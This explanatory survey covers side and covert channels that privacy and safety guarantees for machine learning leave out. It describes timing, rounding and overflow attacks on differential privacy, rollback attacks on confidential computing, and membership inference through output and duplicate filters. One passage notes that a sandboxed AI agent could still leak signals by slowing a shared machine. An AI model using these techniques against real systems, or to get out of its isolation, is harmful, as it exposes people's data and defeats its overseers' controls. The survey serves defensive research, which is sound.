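# Leakage channels left out of safety and privacy guarantees for deployed machine learning

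## What a guarantee covers and what a leakage channel is

Companies and public bodies that run machine learning systems make promises about what those systems keep secret. A model's maker may state that nobody can use the model to work out whether a given person's records were in the training data. A chatbot's operator may state that its staff cannot read what users type. Some promises rest on a mathematical proof, others on special hardware or ordinary software controls.

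A guarantee is a claim that a stated attacker, making stated observations, learns no more than a stated amount about a stated secret. An observation is anything the attacker can measure, including the system's answers, delays, message lengths, memory use and power draw. If the distribution of an observation depends on the secret, the observation is a leakage channel. An unenumerated channel is a leakage channel that is missing from the guarantee's list of observations.

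### The four parts of a guarantee

For an encrypted message, the secret is the text, the attacker is someone who taps the network, and the permitted observation is the string of scrambled bytes. The bound is that the attacker can tell which of two equally long texts was sent barely better than by chance. In practice, claims are often less complete. March 2025 guidance on privacy software from NIST, the US standards agency, mentions vendors who may guarantee that their product makes it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. That claim includes a secret and an absolute bound, but no attacker or permitted observations.

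A proof covers only the observations it lists. Suppose a theorem limits what an attacker can learn from a system's output. If the attacker can also measure the running time, that may reveal the whole secret, even though the theorem is still true and the output reveals almost nothing. However, a limit on what the output and running time reveal together also limits what the output reveals alone, since the attacker can always ignore the running time.

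### Covert channels and side channels

The difficulty is older than machine learning. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could give private data to somebody else's program and be sure that the data would not reach the program's owner. Besides obvious routes, such as writing to a file or sending a message, the program can encode a few bits in the bill for its services. It can also hold a shared file open or leave it closed, and its owner can read one bit at a time by trying to open the same file. Or it can alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use while another program on the machine measures the changes in performance. That last signal is noisy, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code gets the message through as long as the effect on performance is not zero.

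Lampson proposed listing the channels and blocking each one, but he recognized that there was "not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity. He suggested limiting how much information a channel can carry as a less demanding alternative.

Lampson used the term "covert channel" for a route that nobody intended for communication. In later usage, a covert channel normally has a deliberate sender. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes the typical sender as a Trojan horse, a program that a malicious user has planted inside the protected system, though it adds that some special kinds of covert channel work without one. A side channel needs no deliberate sender, because the victim's own legitimate software leaks information as a by-product of how engineers implemented or deployed the system.

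Side channels became a serious concern for cryptographers in 1996, with the work of Kocher, in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*. These encryption schemes raise a known number to a secret power. A simple program for the job walks through the secret exponent bit by bit, does an extra multiplication when the bit is 1 and skips it when the bit is 0. An attacker who has recorded many inputs and the total time for each can then recover the exponent one bit at a time:

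1. Assume that the next bit is 1, and compute how long the extra multiplication would take for each recorded input.
2. Subtract those times from the recorded totals.
3. If the totals now vary less from one input to the next, the multiplication really happened and the bit is 1. If they vary more, the guess was wrong.

With 250 timings from a desktop computer of the period, this comparison favoured the correct guess in 88.5 percent of trials. The attacker can detect a wrong bit because the later correlations vanish, and can then go back and correct it. Random delays offer limited protection, because the number of timings an attacker needs grows only with the square of the added noise. In Kocher's example, a system that can be broken with 1,000 timings would still be breakable with ten million after the addition of random delays with a spread of one second.

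None of this contradicted any theorem about the ciphers. Kelsey, Schneier and colleagues explained why in *Side Channel Cryptanalysis of Product Ciphers*, which built on Kocher's paper. A cipher can be viewed as a mathematical function or as a concrete implementation of that function, and cryptanalysts had traditionally attacked only the function. The direct fix for timing leaks is constant-time code, whose control flow, memory accesses and instruction timing do not depend on secrets. Kocher had warned that compilers and memory caches make such code hard to write, and that it is likely to be slow.

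### Differential privacy

The best-known guarantee in machine learning is differential privacy (DP), which bounds how much one person's data can change the distribution of a computation's output. Ratliff and Vadhan (2024), in *A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks*, give the standard definition. A randomised computation M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and for every set S of possible outputs,

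Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one person's data can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times its original value, plus δ. With ε = 0 and δ = 0, the person's data would make no difference. The definition does not rule out learning general facts. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (Kifer, Messing and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Facebook "likes", which correlate with political views. An analyst can discover the correlation under differential privacy and then use it to infer the political views of anyone whose likes are public.

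Programs usually meet the definition by adding random noise. The amount of noise depends on sensitivity, which is the most that one person's data can change a quantity before noise is added.

Suppose a clinic lets researchers ask how many of its patients have a certain illness. A program uses an index to go directly to those patients' files, opens each one to confirm the diagnosis, counts them, and adds noise from the Laplace distribution, a peaked curve centred on zero. One patient changes the count by at most 1, so the sensitivity is 1, and noise of scale 2 gives ε = 0.5 with δ = 0. Any answer is then at most about 1.65 times as likely with a given patient's record as without it.

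The proof still holds for the noisy count, but an attacker who can time the query doesn't need the count. Suppose the program takes 100 milliseconds to start and 5 milliseconds per file, with at most 1 millisecond of variation in the total. The attacker knows of 412 patients with the illness and wants to know whether a certain neighbour is the 413th. The query takes about 2,160 milliseconds without the neighbour's record and about 2,165 with it. Let S be the event that the run lasts longer than 2,162 milliseconds. S has probability 1 with the record and 0 without it, so the definition would require 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ. No ε satisfies this unless δ is 1, which means no privacy at all.

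*Securing Unbounded Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (2025) reports that researchers have found severe violations of differential privacy in real software, through the running times of both users' queries and the routines that generate the noise.

A repaired promise applies the same inequality to the output and running time together. Ratliff and Vadhan call this joint output/timing privacy; timing privacy is the more general term for differential privacy extended to cover running time as well as output. The clinic could achieve this by making every query take as long as the slowest possible one, but that would slow queries down and require a cap on the number of files. Or it could add a random delay scaled to the 5 milliseconds that one patient contributes, which leaves a small δ because a delay cannot be negative. The repaired promise also has limits, since Ratliff and Vadhan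 prove their results for an idealised machine on which every instruction takes one unit of time, and leave physical clocks to future work.

### Training a model with differential privacy

Training a neural network means nudging its parameters many thousands of times. Each nudge follows the gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction in which a training example would push the parameters. The standard private method is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), which *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) writes out as follows. For each example i in a batch B, compute the gradient g_i and shrink it if its length exceeds a limit C:

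ḡ_i = g_i · min(1, C / ‖g_i‖).

The algorithm then sums the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, divides by the batch size, and uses the result to update the parameters. Clipping bounds the sensitivity, since adding or removing one example changes the sum by at most C. Each step loses some privacy, and the final ε and δ account for the total loss across all steps.

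Google's one-billion-parameter language model VaultGemma has a guarantee of this kind. Google trained it from scratch with DP-SGD, over 100,000 steps with about 518,000 text sequences in each batch. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The secret is whether a particular sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments) was in the training data. The attacker may be anyone, with any amount of computing power. The observations are the trained parameters and anything that can be computed from them.

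The unit of privacy is a single sequence, and a long document fills several. Copies of a document also count as separate units. Sampling could draw one document up to seven times, although for most documents the figure was below three. Kifer and colleagues note that protection for a group of k records weakens to roughly kε, which is 14 for seven copies, too large to offer meaningful protection. The guarantee does not cover the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and is not private, so it may reveal something about the data used to build it. The guarantee also does not cover the behaviour of any server that later runs the model.

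### Membership inference and how to score it

Researchers test such a guarantee from outside with membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a given record was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a game. A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to choose whether to show the attacker a training example or one the model was not trained on. The attacker queries the model and guesses which kind of example it was shown.

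An attack's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that it correctly flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. Accuracy alone can mislead badly. Carlini and colleagues compare two attacks with the same accuracy. One identifies a known 0.1 percent of people with certainty and tosses a coin for everyone else, and the other is right 50.05 percent of the time about anybody. Only the first is dangerous to anyone. They also found that a simple attack, which flags examples on which the model makes small errors, reached 60 percent accuracy against an image classifier but had a TPR of 0 at an FPR of 0.1 percent. They therefore argued for reporting TPR at a fixed low FPR, and *LeakBoost* (2026), a recent attack paper, still treats that as the convention.

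The measure also fits the definition of differential privacy. Kifer and colleagues show that, leaving δ aside, no test can have a TPR above e^ε times its FPR. At an FPR of 5 percent, the limit on TPR is just above 8 percent for ε = 0.5 and about 13 percent for ε = 1. At ε = 3 the limit exceeds 100 percent, so it has no effect. At VaultGemma's ε of 2 and an FPR of 0.1 percent, an attack on a single sequence could flag at most about 0.74 percent of members.

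Membership inference works against language models without such protection, but not very well. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models of up to one billion parameters to calibrate one of the strongest known attacks. Under typical training conditions, the attack's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random member above a random non-member) stayed below 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing. This is mildly reassuring about what a model's predictions reveal, but the attack did not use delays, packet sizes or filters, so the result does not apply to them.

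### How a language model service answers a request

Deploying a language model makes many things observable that the mathematics of training leaves out, and most of them come from the way servers save time. The server first splits the user's text, the prompt, into tokens. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia et al., 2025) divides what follows into two phases, prefill and decoding. In prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. It then generates the remaining tokens one by one in the decoding phase, each depending on all the tokens before it. The server stores intermediate results in a key-value (KV) cache to avoid recomputing them for the earlier tokens at every step.

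*TaxBreak* (2026) explains that servers batch many users' requests together because decoding for a single user leaves much of the processor idle. Services also generally stream their answers, sending tokens as the model produces them, so an observer can time and measure a series of small messages instead of one large one.

The time to first token (TTFT) depends on the length of the prompt, the queue, and whether the server has already processed the same opening text. *PrefixBench-H100* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) reports measurements of the last two effects on one Nvidia H100 processor. With a shared opening of 8,192 tokens, reusing the KV cache cut the median TTFT from 345 to 53 milliseconds under vLLM, a widely used serving program. Both serving programs tested reuse the cache by default. Under vLLM, the average wait in the queue rose from almost zero with one request in progress to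 154 milliseconds with 32. The researchers were studying speed and did not attempt an attack, but both results mean that one customer's delay can depend on what other customers are doing.

### Confidential computing and attestation

Users of a cloud service must normally trust whoever runs the machines, since an administrator can read a program's memory. Confidential computing is hardware isolation meant to prevent this. The processor keeps the program's memory encrypted or otherwise inaccessible, even to an operator who controls the rest of the machine. Attestation gives users evidence of this protection by having the hardware sign a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. A user's device can check the signature and the fingerprint before it sends any data.

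The secret here is the program's data, the attacker is the operator, and the observation the hardware blocks is reading memory directly. But the operator still allocates memory, schedules the processor and carries the network traffic, so it can see how much memory the program uses, when the program is busy, and how long its messages are. Attestation does not prevent these leaks, because it identifies the software, and a program that leaks through its running time can still have a valid fingerprint.

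### Privacy guarantees and safety guarantees

All the guarantees so far limit what someone can learn, whereas a safety guarantee limits what a system does. One kind does not imply the other. For example, a model with flawless differential privacy can still write instructions for a burglary. Safety guarantees still create leakage channels, or leave existing ones open, in ways that are not clear from their wording.

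Even if a filter blocks every output in which a coding assistant repeats its training data word for word, a user who submits a passage and sees the answer withheld learns that the passage was in the training data. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) turned such a filter into a near-perfect membership test. They trace the problem to privacy methods that treat a model as if it "existed in a vacuum", when it is deployed with filters and other components.

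Isolation is another safety guarantee. An operator may run an AI agent in a sandbox with no network connection and no access to outside files, but the agent can still send Lampson's noisy signal by slowing down the machine it shares with other programs. Or engineers may prove that a password-checking program never reads memory outside its allotted space. Even if the proof is correct, the program may compare passwords letter by letter and stop at the first mismatch, so an attacker can infer from a slower refusal that more of the guess was right.

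## How differential privacy leaks through rounding and running time

Proofs of differential privacy usually treat noise as an infinitely precise real number and ignore how long a program takes to generate it. But computers round numbers, and an observer can measure their running time. Researchers have broken the privacy guarantee by exploiting rounding and by exploiting running time, and the usual fix for rounding was itself vulnerable to timing attacks.

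### Noise values that a computer cannot produce

Mironov (2012), in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, found the rounding problem in software that adds Laplace noise. The textbook procedure for generating this noise can never return certain numbers. An attacker trying to decide which of two datasets produced a released answer can therefore rule out one that would have required an impossible noise value. All four general-purpose systems then publicly available were vulnerable, and a few queries were enough.

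The gaps come from the way computers store numbers. Most programs use "doubles", a format with one bit for the sign, 11 for the scale and 52 for the digits. Doubles lie close together near zero and further apart as they grow. An interval of width 2⁻³² contains about 131,000 of them just above 10, but about 16,000 just above 100.

*Are We There Yet?* (Jin, McMurtry and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the consequence with a puzzle. A computer subtracts y from z and gets 0.1234567890004. The attacker does not know z, but knows that y is 0, 2,000 or 20,000.

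- If y were 2,000, z would have to be 2000.1234567890004. Doubles near 2,000 are about 2.3 × 10⁻¹³ apart, and the closest ones are 2000.1234567890003 and 2000.1234567890006. The computer cannot store the number in between.
- If y were 20,000, z would have to be 20000.1234567890004. Doubles of that size are about 3.6 × 10⁻¹² apart, and this value is missing too.
- If y is 0, z is simply 0.1234567890004. Doubles of that size are about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ apart, so the computer can store every digit shown.

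The attacker can therefore conclude that y is 0 without learning z. The attack on a private release works the same way. For each candidate dataset, the attacker subtracts that dataset's true answer from the released number and checks whether the noise generator could have produced the difference. As with the clinic's timed query, an event that is possible under only one of two neighbouring datasets violates the guarantee for every finite ε, unless δ is at least the probability of that event.

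The guarantee already counted the output among the things an observer could see. But its proof assumed an ideal number, whereas the program released a rounded one whose last few bits carried extra information. Mironov's snapping mechanism fixes this by truncating and rounding the noisy result so that a proof applies to the number the program releases. Jin and colleagues note that the fix somewhat weakens privacy and reduces accuracy.

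### The attack on Gaussian noise and DP-SGD

DP-SGD uses Gaussian noise, and Mironov's attack does not carry over directly because programs generate Gaussian noise differently. Jin and colleagues worked out an attack for the common methods. One of them, the polar method, works as follows:

1. Choose two random fractions, each a whole number divided by a large constant R.
2. Rescale both to lie between −1 and 1, and add their squares to get r. If r is zero or greater than 1, start again.
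3. Multiply each rescaled fraction by √(−2 ln r / r). This gives two independent Gaussian samples, s₁ and s₂. Return s₁ and keep s₂ for the next call.

Rearranging the last step gives r = exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2). Since both fractions had the denominator R, r · R² must be a whole number. An attacker who knows s₂ can test a candidate for s₁ by computing exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2) · R² and checking whether the result is whole. Rounding makes the test inexact, so Jin and colleagues also tried 50 neighbouring values in each direction, which makes some errors unavoidable. The attacker can get s₂ from a second query, or from another entry when the program releases a list of noisy numbers.

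The programming language Go uses a different generator, the Ziggurat method, which is easier to attack. It nearly always returns a random integer multiplied by one of 128 constants, which are public in the source code. With only one sample, an attacker can divide the candidate noise by each constant and check whether any result is a whole number.

Jin and colleagues first attacked a noisy count of large loans in a German credit dataset, where the true count was either 0 or 1. Against Go's noise generator, the attacker could make an informed guess in at least 76 percent of cases, and at least 99 percent of those guesses were correct. Against the generators in NumPy and PyTorch, the attacker could make an informed guess in 1.7 to 92.8 percent of cases, depending on the settings, and at least 89 percent of those guesses were correct.

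They then attacked DP-SGD as implemented in Opacus, Facebook's library for private training. The setting was federated learning, in which each participant computes a gradient on its own data, adds noise and sends the result to a central server. The server, acting as the attacker, knew two candidate batches of 64 handwritten digits, differing in one image, and had to decide which had produced the noisy gradient. The model had 26,010 parameters, each with its own noise, so the server could repeat the test 26,010 times on one gradient.

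The attack succeeded up to 92.56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The privacy settings ranged from ε = 0.1 to ε = 0.68, and even at 0.68 a valid guarantee would limit any attacker to about 66 percent. This result needed a batch in which every image showed the same digit except for one picture of a zero. With an extra image that resembled the rest of the batch, the attack did no better than chance. That limits the practical danger, but differential privacy is supposed to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets.

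Adding more noise made the attack on DP-SGD more successful. Double-precision numbers are further apart at larger magnitudes, so when the noise is larger, more of the values an ideal generator could return are missing. An operator who lowered ε for extra safety would have made this leak worse. Jin and colleagues reported the flaw to the maintainers of Opacus, who proposed a fix.

### Sums that change more than the proof allows

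Even a correct noise generator must use the right scale, which depends on sensitivity. In 2022 Sílvia Casacuberta and three colleagues reported that essentially all differential privacy libraries underestimated the sensitivity of sums, because the libraries calculated it for exact arithmetic but added the numbers in computer arithmetic.

Integer overflow can make a program's true sensitivity much larger than its theoretical sensitivity. A signed 32-bit integer can hold at most 2,147,483,647, and on many systems adding 1 to that number gives −2,147,483,648. Suppose each person contributes 0 or 1 to a total that has reached the limit. The theoretical sensitivity is 1, but one more person can change the program's total by more than four billion, which noise of scale 2 cannot hide. Rounding during a long floating-point addition can also push the true sensitivity above its theoretical value.

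Desfontaines's *Tiny bits matter* describes a newer kind of rounding attack, the precision-based attack, which affected the open-source libraries diffprivlib, SmartNoise Core and OpenDP.

Ordinary programming mistakes can have the same effect. *Privacy in theory, bugs in practice* (Erb and Fitzsimons) reports an audit of 12 open-source libraries that found 13 previously unknown privacy violations. SmartNoise's covariance function calculated the sensitivity for data clipped to a fixed range but then used the unclipped data. Diffprivlib's linear regression used a lower bound in place of an upper bound. Opacus derived a training parameter from the exact number of records, which is itself private when neighbouring datasets differ by one record. Only Google's library correctly handled infinities and "not a number", a special value that slips past range checks because every comparison with it is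 false.

### Discrete noise and the time it takes to draw

The cleanest way to prevent leaks from rounding is to add noise that takes only whole-number values, which a computer can represent exactly. *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* (Canonne, Kamath and Steinke, 2020) proposes such noise, with the same level of privacy and accuracy as continuous Gaussian noise. Google's privacy team developed a similar replacement for Laplace noise. Jin and colleagues trained their digit classifier with discrete noise and found that it was as accurate as with continuous noise when the grid of possible noise values was fine enough.

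But they also found that the new generators took longer to produce larger noise. The generator of Canonne and colleagues starts by drawing from the geometric distribution, which counts the failures before the first success in a series of coin tosses:

1. Set a counter to zero and toss a biased coin.
2. If it comes up tails, add 1 to the counter and toss again.
3. At the first heads, stop and return the counter.

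Returning the number n takes n + 1 tosses. If each toss takes a microseconds and everything else takes b, the total time is b + a(n + 1), which increases linearly with n. To get Laplace noise, the program transforms this number in a way that preserves its relative size and attaches a random sign. To get Gaussian noise, it draws Laplace candidates, rejects some of them and returns the first one it accepts, unchanged. Larger results therefore tend to take longer to generate at every stage.

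Canonne and colleagues had attributed the timing risk to the rejection step and argued that its duration reveals nothing about the accepted candidate. Jin and colleagues identified a leak from the coin tosses that generate each candidate. Google's generator has the same weakness, although it doesn't use coin tosses. It searches for a value by repeatedly splitting the range of possible values according to their probability, and it needs more splits to reach large, improbable values.

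Suppose a released answer is 20 and an attacker knows the true answer is either 30 or 60. If the attacker estimates from the running time that the size of the noise is between 8 and 10, the true answer must be between 10 and 12 or between 28 and 30. Only 30 fits, so in this case the attacker can identify the true answer without knowing whether the noise was positive or negative.

Jin and colleagues timed both implementations on a processor core with no other programs running. Averaged over more than a million draws for each value, the running time rose linearly with the size of the noise. Guessing the size from one measurement was harder. For the coin-tossing Laplace generator at scale 1, the timing attack identified the exact size in 42.1 percent of cases, which they compared with 10 percent for a random guess among ten values. That baseline is too low, because small values are far more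 common than large ones. About 46 percent of all draws at scale 1 are zero, so an attacker who always guessed zero without timing anything would do slightly better than the timing attack.

Their best-known figure is open to a similar doubt. In an end-to-end test, they attacked a sum of credit amounts with noise from Google's generator and a limit of 5,000 per person. The attacker knew the two possible sums and used both the released number and the running time. The success rate rose from 69.15 percent at ε = 1 to as high as 99.65 percent in tests up to ε = 10. But an attacker who ignored the running time could choose whichever sum was closer to the released number. With Laplace noise, that rule is right with probability 1 − ½e^(−ε/2), which is 69.7 percent at ε = 1 and 99.66 percent at ε = 10. The test therefore provides no evidence that timing helped the attacker. The averaged timings are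 better evidence because they show that running time depends on a value that must stay secret for the privacy proof to hold.

The attack is also harder when the rest of the query takes a long and variable time, which hides differences of a few microseconds. In DP-SGD, the attacker would see only the total time for thousands of draws, which reveals little about any one of them.

Implementers can fix the timing leak by making the noise generator take the same time for every value, or by drawing the noise in advance, when nobody can time it. In the sum experiment, padding each draw to 41 microseconds lengthened the average run by 10.5 percent. Draws that need longer than this are rare, and their probability counts towards δ.

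### Queries whose running time depends on the data

Even after the noise generator is fixed, a query's running time can leak information. *Differential Privacy Under Fire* (Haeberlen, Pierce and Narayan, 2011) studied this problem before the work on noise generators, in systems that let analysts submit their own programs. Two such systems, PINQ and Airavat, were supposed to keep any query differentially private, even one from a hostile analyst. The paper described several attacks, all of which worked against PINQ and some against Airavat. These are covert channels in Lampson's sense, since the analyst deliberately writes the query to send a signal. For instance, the query can look for a particular person's record and run for a long time if it finds one.

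The privacy budget, which is the total ε that the system allows an analyst to use, can leak the same information. Teaching slides from Duke University give the example of a query that examines each record and, if it finds an embarrassing one, runs a sub-query that uses a large share of the budget. The analyst ignores the noisy answer and checks how much of the budget is left.

An attacker may not need a custom program. *Side-channel attacks on query-based data anonymization* describes attacks that exploit query optimisation, in which a database skips parts of a query that the data make unnecessary. The attacker can include a clause that is slow or causes an error, then see whether the database ran it. These attacks were 100 percent accurate and could reconstruct millions of records perfectly. The attack on one target, the differentially private system CHORUS-v2, worked with a total privacy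 budget below ε = 1.

Haeberlen and colleagues built a defence that closed the channels a remote attacker could use, but it made queries slower. Kifer and colleagues recommend making queries take the same time regardless of the data where practical. Otherwise, they suggest using a little of the privacy budget on a noisy estimate of the dataset's size and basing a delay on that estimate. Another option is predictive mitigation, in which the system predicts how long a query should take and holds any early answer until then. If a query overruns, the system raises its prediction and holds the answer until the new time.

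### A guarantee for output and time together

These defences needed a definition of success. In 2023 Ben Dov, David, Naor and Tzalik supplied the one that the clinic's repaired promise used, joint output/timing privacy. If Y and T are a program's output and running time on one dataset, and Y′ and T′ are those on a neighbouring dataset, every set S of output–time pairs must satisfy

Pr[(Y, T) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[(Y′, T′) ∈ S] + δ.

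The version that Ratliff and Vadhan use also requires the inequality to hold for any two starting states of the machine, such as different contents of memory, because the starting state can affect the running time.

Checking output and running time separately is not enough, as Ratliff and Vadhan show with a small program. It takes a secret bit, tosses a fair coin, and returns either the bit or its opposite. The output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the secret, so it reveals nothing on its own. The program executes 6 instructions when it returns the true bit and 7 when it returns the opposite. Both running times are equally likely for either secret, so the time alone also reveals nothing. But an attacker who sees both the output and the running time can work out the secret every time.

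Ratliff and Vadhan add a measure of how much the running time reveals once the output is known. If the output is (ε₁, δ₁)-private and the running time is (ε₂, δ₂)-private in this sense, the two together are (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂)-private. An operator can therefore set the two privacy budgets separately, which is useful because noise in the running time, unlike noise in the output, delays answers without making them less accurate.

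One way to achieve timing privacy starts by bounding a program's timing stability, the counterpart of sensitivity for running time. A program is timing-stable with bound t if one person's data can change its running time by at most t. For example, in a program that adds up records, each record takes three instructions, so t = 3. The program then waits a random time before releasing its answer.

The delay resembles Laplace noise with scale t/ε. Since a delay cannot be negative, Ratliff and Vadhan centre it on a positive value μ and cut off anything below zero. A small risk remains at the cut-off. If the program finishes almost at once, with practically no delay, the attacker may be able to rule out the dataset with the additional record, because processing it would have taken longer. The same can happen at the upper end, since the delay has a maximum. With a maximum of at least 2μ, the two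 risks together amount to at most

δ = 2e^(−ε(μ − t)/t).

In the clinic example, t is 5 milliseconds. Ignoring the query's small natural variation, a timing budget of ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶ requires an average delay of about 150 milliseconds. Combined with the count's own ε of 0.5, this gives a guarantee of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ against an attacker who sees both the answer and the time. The guarantee also requires a noise generator whose running time does not depend on the noise.

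### What timing privacy cannot achieve

Timing stability limits which programs the method can cover. If each record adds at most t to the running time, the total can grow no faster than the number of records. Sorting time grows faster than that, so the method does not cover a standard private median on datasets of unlimited size.

Random delay also leaves δ above zero, so Ratliff and Vadhan examined whether any program can achieve joint privacy with δ = 0, known as pure privacy. If there is a public limit on the size of the dataset, padding every run to the worst case is enough. Without such a limit, they proved in *Securing Unbounded Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* that some useless answers are unavoidable. The argument concerns a program that estimates how many records it has:

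1. On an empty dataset, the program takes some average time t₀, so at least half its runs finish within 2t₀.
2. Now add records one at a time. With δ = 0, each added record can shrink the probability of an event by a factor of at most e^ε, so a possible event never becomes impossible. Even with n records, the program must sometimes finish within 2t₀.
3. In so short a time it can produce only a limited set of answers, and this set must be the same for every dataset. If n is very large, all of these answers are far too small.

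By the theorem, the estimate is wrong by more than n − c, for some constant c, with probability at least p, where p is the smallest non-zero probability that the machine can generate within 2t₀. If the machine's only source of randomness is a fair coin, p is at least 2^(−2t₀) however large the dataset becomes. But if the machine has access to n and can draw a random number between 0 and n in one step, p can shrink as n grows, in proportion to a power of 1/n. Ratliff and Vadhan constructed programs that achieve this. The programs make a rough private estimate of the dataset's size, discard any records beyond it, and then run a method designed for a known maximum size. An earlier conversion by Ben Dov and colleagues had a constant probability of error and could take exponentially long.

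The limits are stricter if the guarantee protects a whole person instead of a single record. Ghazi and Ratliff, in *On User-Level Differential Privacy and Timing Attacks*, consider a program that counts the distinct customers in a list of transactions. One customer changes the count by only 1, but may have made a million transactions, all of which the program has to read. Having the program cap each customer's transactions does not solve this, because it must still find and discard the surplus. They proved that if a person can contribute any number of records, no program can have even approximate timing privacy and remain useful on all datasets. This holds even if the program needs to be accurate only on datasets in which everybody contributes a few records. Useful guarantees are possible with a public cap on contributions, or if no person accounts for more than a fixed fraction of the data.

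### Private training on a hostile server

These theorems assume an idealised machine and an attacker who times each run from outside. The operator of a server can do much more. *MammothDP* (Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues, 2026) tries to protect private training from such an operator. It is motivated by the European Health Data Space, an EU scheme that requires studies to process sensitive data in a secure environment and release only anonymised results. Combining confidential computing, which seems to meet the first requirement, with differential privacy, which seems to meet the second, leaks information through running time.

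Kirschte and colleagues attacked S-BDT, a differentially private method that makes predictions by combining many small decision trees. With ε = 0.1, an attack with a false positive rate of 0.002 should have a true positive rate of at most about 0.0022. Their attack reached a true positive rate of 0.29 by checking only whether training took longer than 2.64 seconds.

The set-up strongly favoured the attacker. The training sets contained only three records, so one extra record was a large share of the work, and each model had 30,000 trees, which multiplied the difference. Each case had only 500 models, so a false positive rate of 0.002 is a single false alarm. The exact ratio is therefore uncertain, but around 145 correct detections against one false alarm is far beyond what ε = 0.1 allows. The experiment proves that the channel exists but does not show how visible one record would be among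 100,000.

Kirschte and colleagues reject padding every dataset to a fixed size with dummy records as a fix, because differential privacy has to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, including pairs larger than the chosen size. Choosing a larger size wastes more computation and leaves the same problem for datasets that exceed it. The operator could also switch to a definition in which neighbouring datasets always have the same number of records, but this definition does not protect dataset size, which the running time would still reveal.

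MammothDP instead makes the running time depend on a noisy record count. For a dataset of l records, the data owners choose the length

l′ = l + Z + 2σ,

where Z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. They add dummy records to reach l′, or remove real ones if l′ is smaller than l, which happens about 2 percent of the time. All the training loops then run over l′ records. With σ = 5,013, this costs an extra ε of 0.001 and δ of 10⁻¹¹. The average padding is about 10,000 records, which is modest for a dataset of 120,000 but absurd for one of three.

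### Rollback attacks

A hostile operator can also repeat the computation, because confidential computing does not guarantee that a program is using the latest version of its saved state. In a rollback attack, the operator restarts the program from an old copy of that state, in which the privacy budget is still unused. The program then answers the same query again with fresh noise. After enough repetitions, the operator can average out the noise.

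An earlier defence, ElephantDP, keeps a counter in storage that the operator cannot rewind. The program performs the computation, saves its updated state, advances the counter, and only then releases the result. This stops the operator from collecting several noisy answers while the privacy budget is charged for only one. But the operator can let the computation run, record its timing, and kill the program before it saves anything. Because the counter has not advanced, the operator can repeat this as often as necessary. Each timing may reveal very little, but the operator can combine many of them, just as Kocher's attack could overcome random delays with more timings. ElephantDP's guarantee limits the number of answers released, but not the number of computations an attacker can observe.

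MammothDP reverses the order by recording in the protected storage, before training begins, a fingerprint of all the inputs so far, so that an old copy no longer matches. If the program crashes, it can repeat only the latest computation, with the same input and random numbers. A repeated run therefore follows the same steps and produces no new noise to average. On physical hardware, though, the operator could still average out measurement errors by repeating the run, so the defence also depends on the code's running time not varying with the data.

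### What the constant-time version covers

An operator can also track which parts of memory the program uses, or interrupt it after each instruction, to see which branch of a decision tree a record follows and so learn something about that person's attributes. The same methods can show which records a training round uses, which is serious because the proof gives a smaller ε by assuming that the random selection stays secret. The time taken by arithmetic can also reveal information about the numbers involved. On one Intel processor, a multiplication normally takes 4 clock cycles but can take more than 200 when a number is extremely close to zero.

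MammothDP's constant-time version reads every record in a fixed order, evaluates every branch of every tree, and discards the results it does not need. It replaces ordinary arithmetic with slower routines designed to take a fixed time, and uses a constant-time noise generator. These changes made training 1.6 to 69.4 times slower than with the original S-BDT.

The repaired guarantee is that the running time reveals no more than the noisy record count. Kirschte and colleagues prove this for an idealised machine on which each operation, including drawing a noise sample, takes one step. They also tested the compiled program with Microwalk, a tool that compares the branches taken and the memory addresses used on different inputs. It found no differences across 100 random inputs for each component. This is good evidence against those two kinds of leak, but the test does not measure how long each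 instruction takes on a physical processor. The threat model covers only timing differences, including those caused by control flow and memory access, so it leaves out power draw.

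## Filters and preprocessing around the model

The timing attacks used information that attackers could observe but privacy proofs had left out. Debenedetti and colleagues found leaks that need only a model's ordinary answers, which every proof about a model already treats as visible. These proofs leave out the software around the model. An operator may remove duplicate records or build a tokenizer from the data before training, and block some answers or refuse some queries afterwards.

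Filters and preprocessing steps can treat one person's data differently because of somebody else's. A duplicate filter, for example, deletes a record only if a similar one exists. An attacker who supplies a record and can find out what happened to it learns whether a similar one was there.

### Removing duplicates from training data

Developers remove duplicates from training data because models are much more likely to memorise repeated material. Some filters detect exact copies, and others detect anything sufficiently similar. The filter then either deletes every copy or keeps one.

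Suppose the filter deletes every copy, and an attacker wants to know whether a certain photograph of a cat is in the training data.

1. Before training, the attacker adds a copy of the photograph to the data, labelled "truck".
2. If the original is there, the filter deletes both. If not, the mislabelled copy stays and the model trains on it.
3. After training, the attacker asks the model to classify the photograph. High confidence in "truck" means that the copy survived, so the original was absent.

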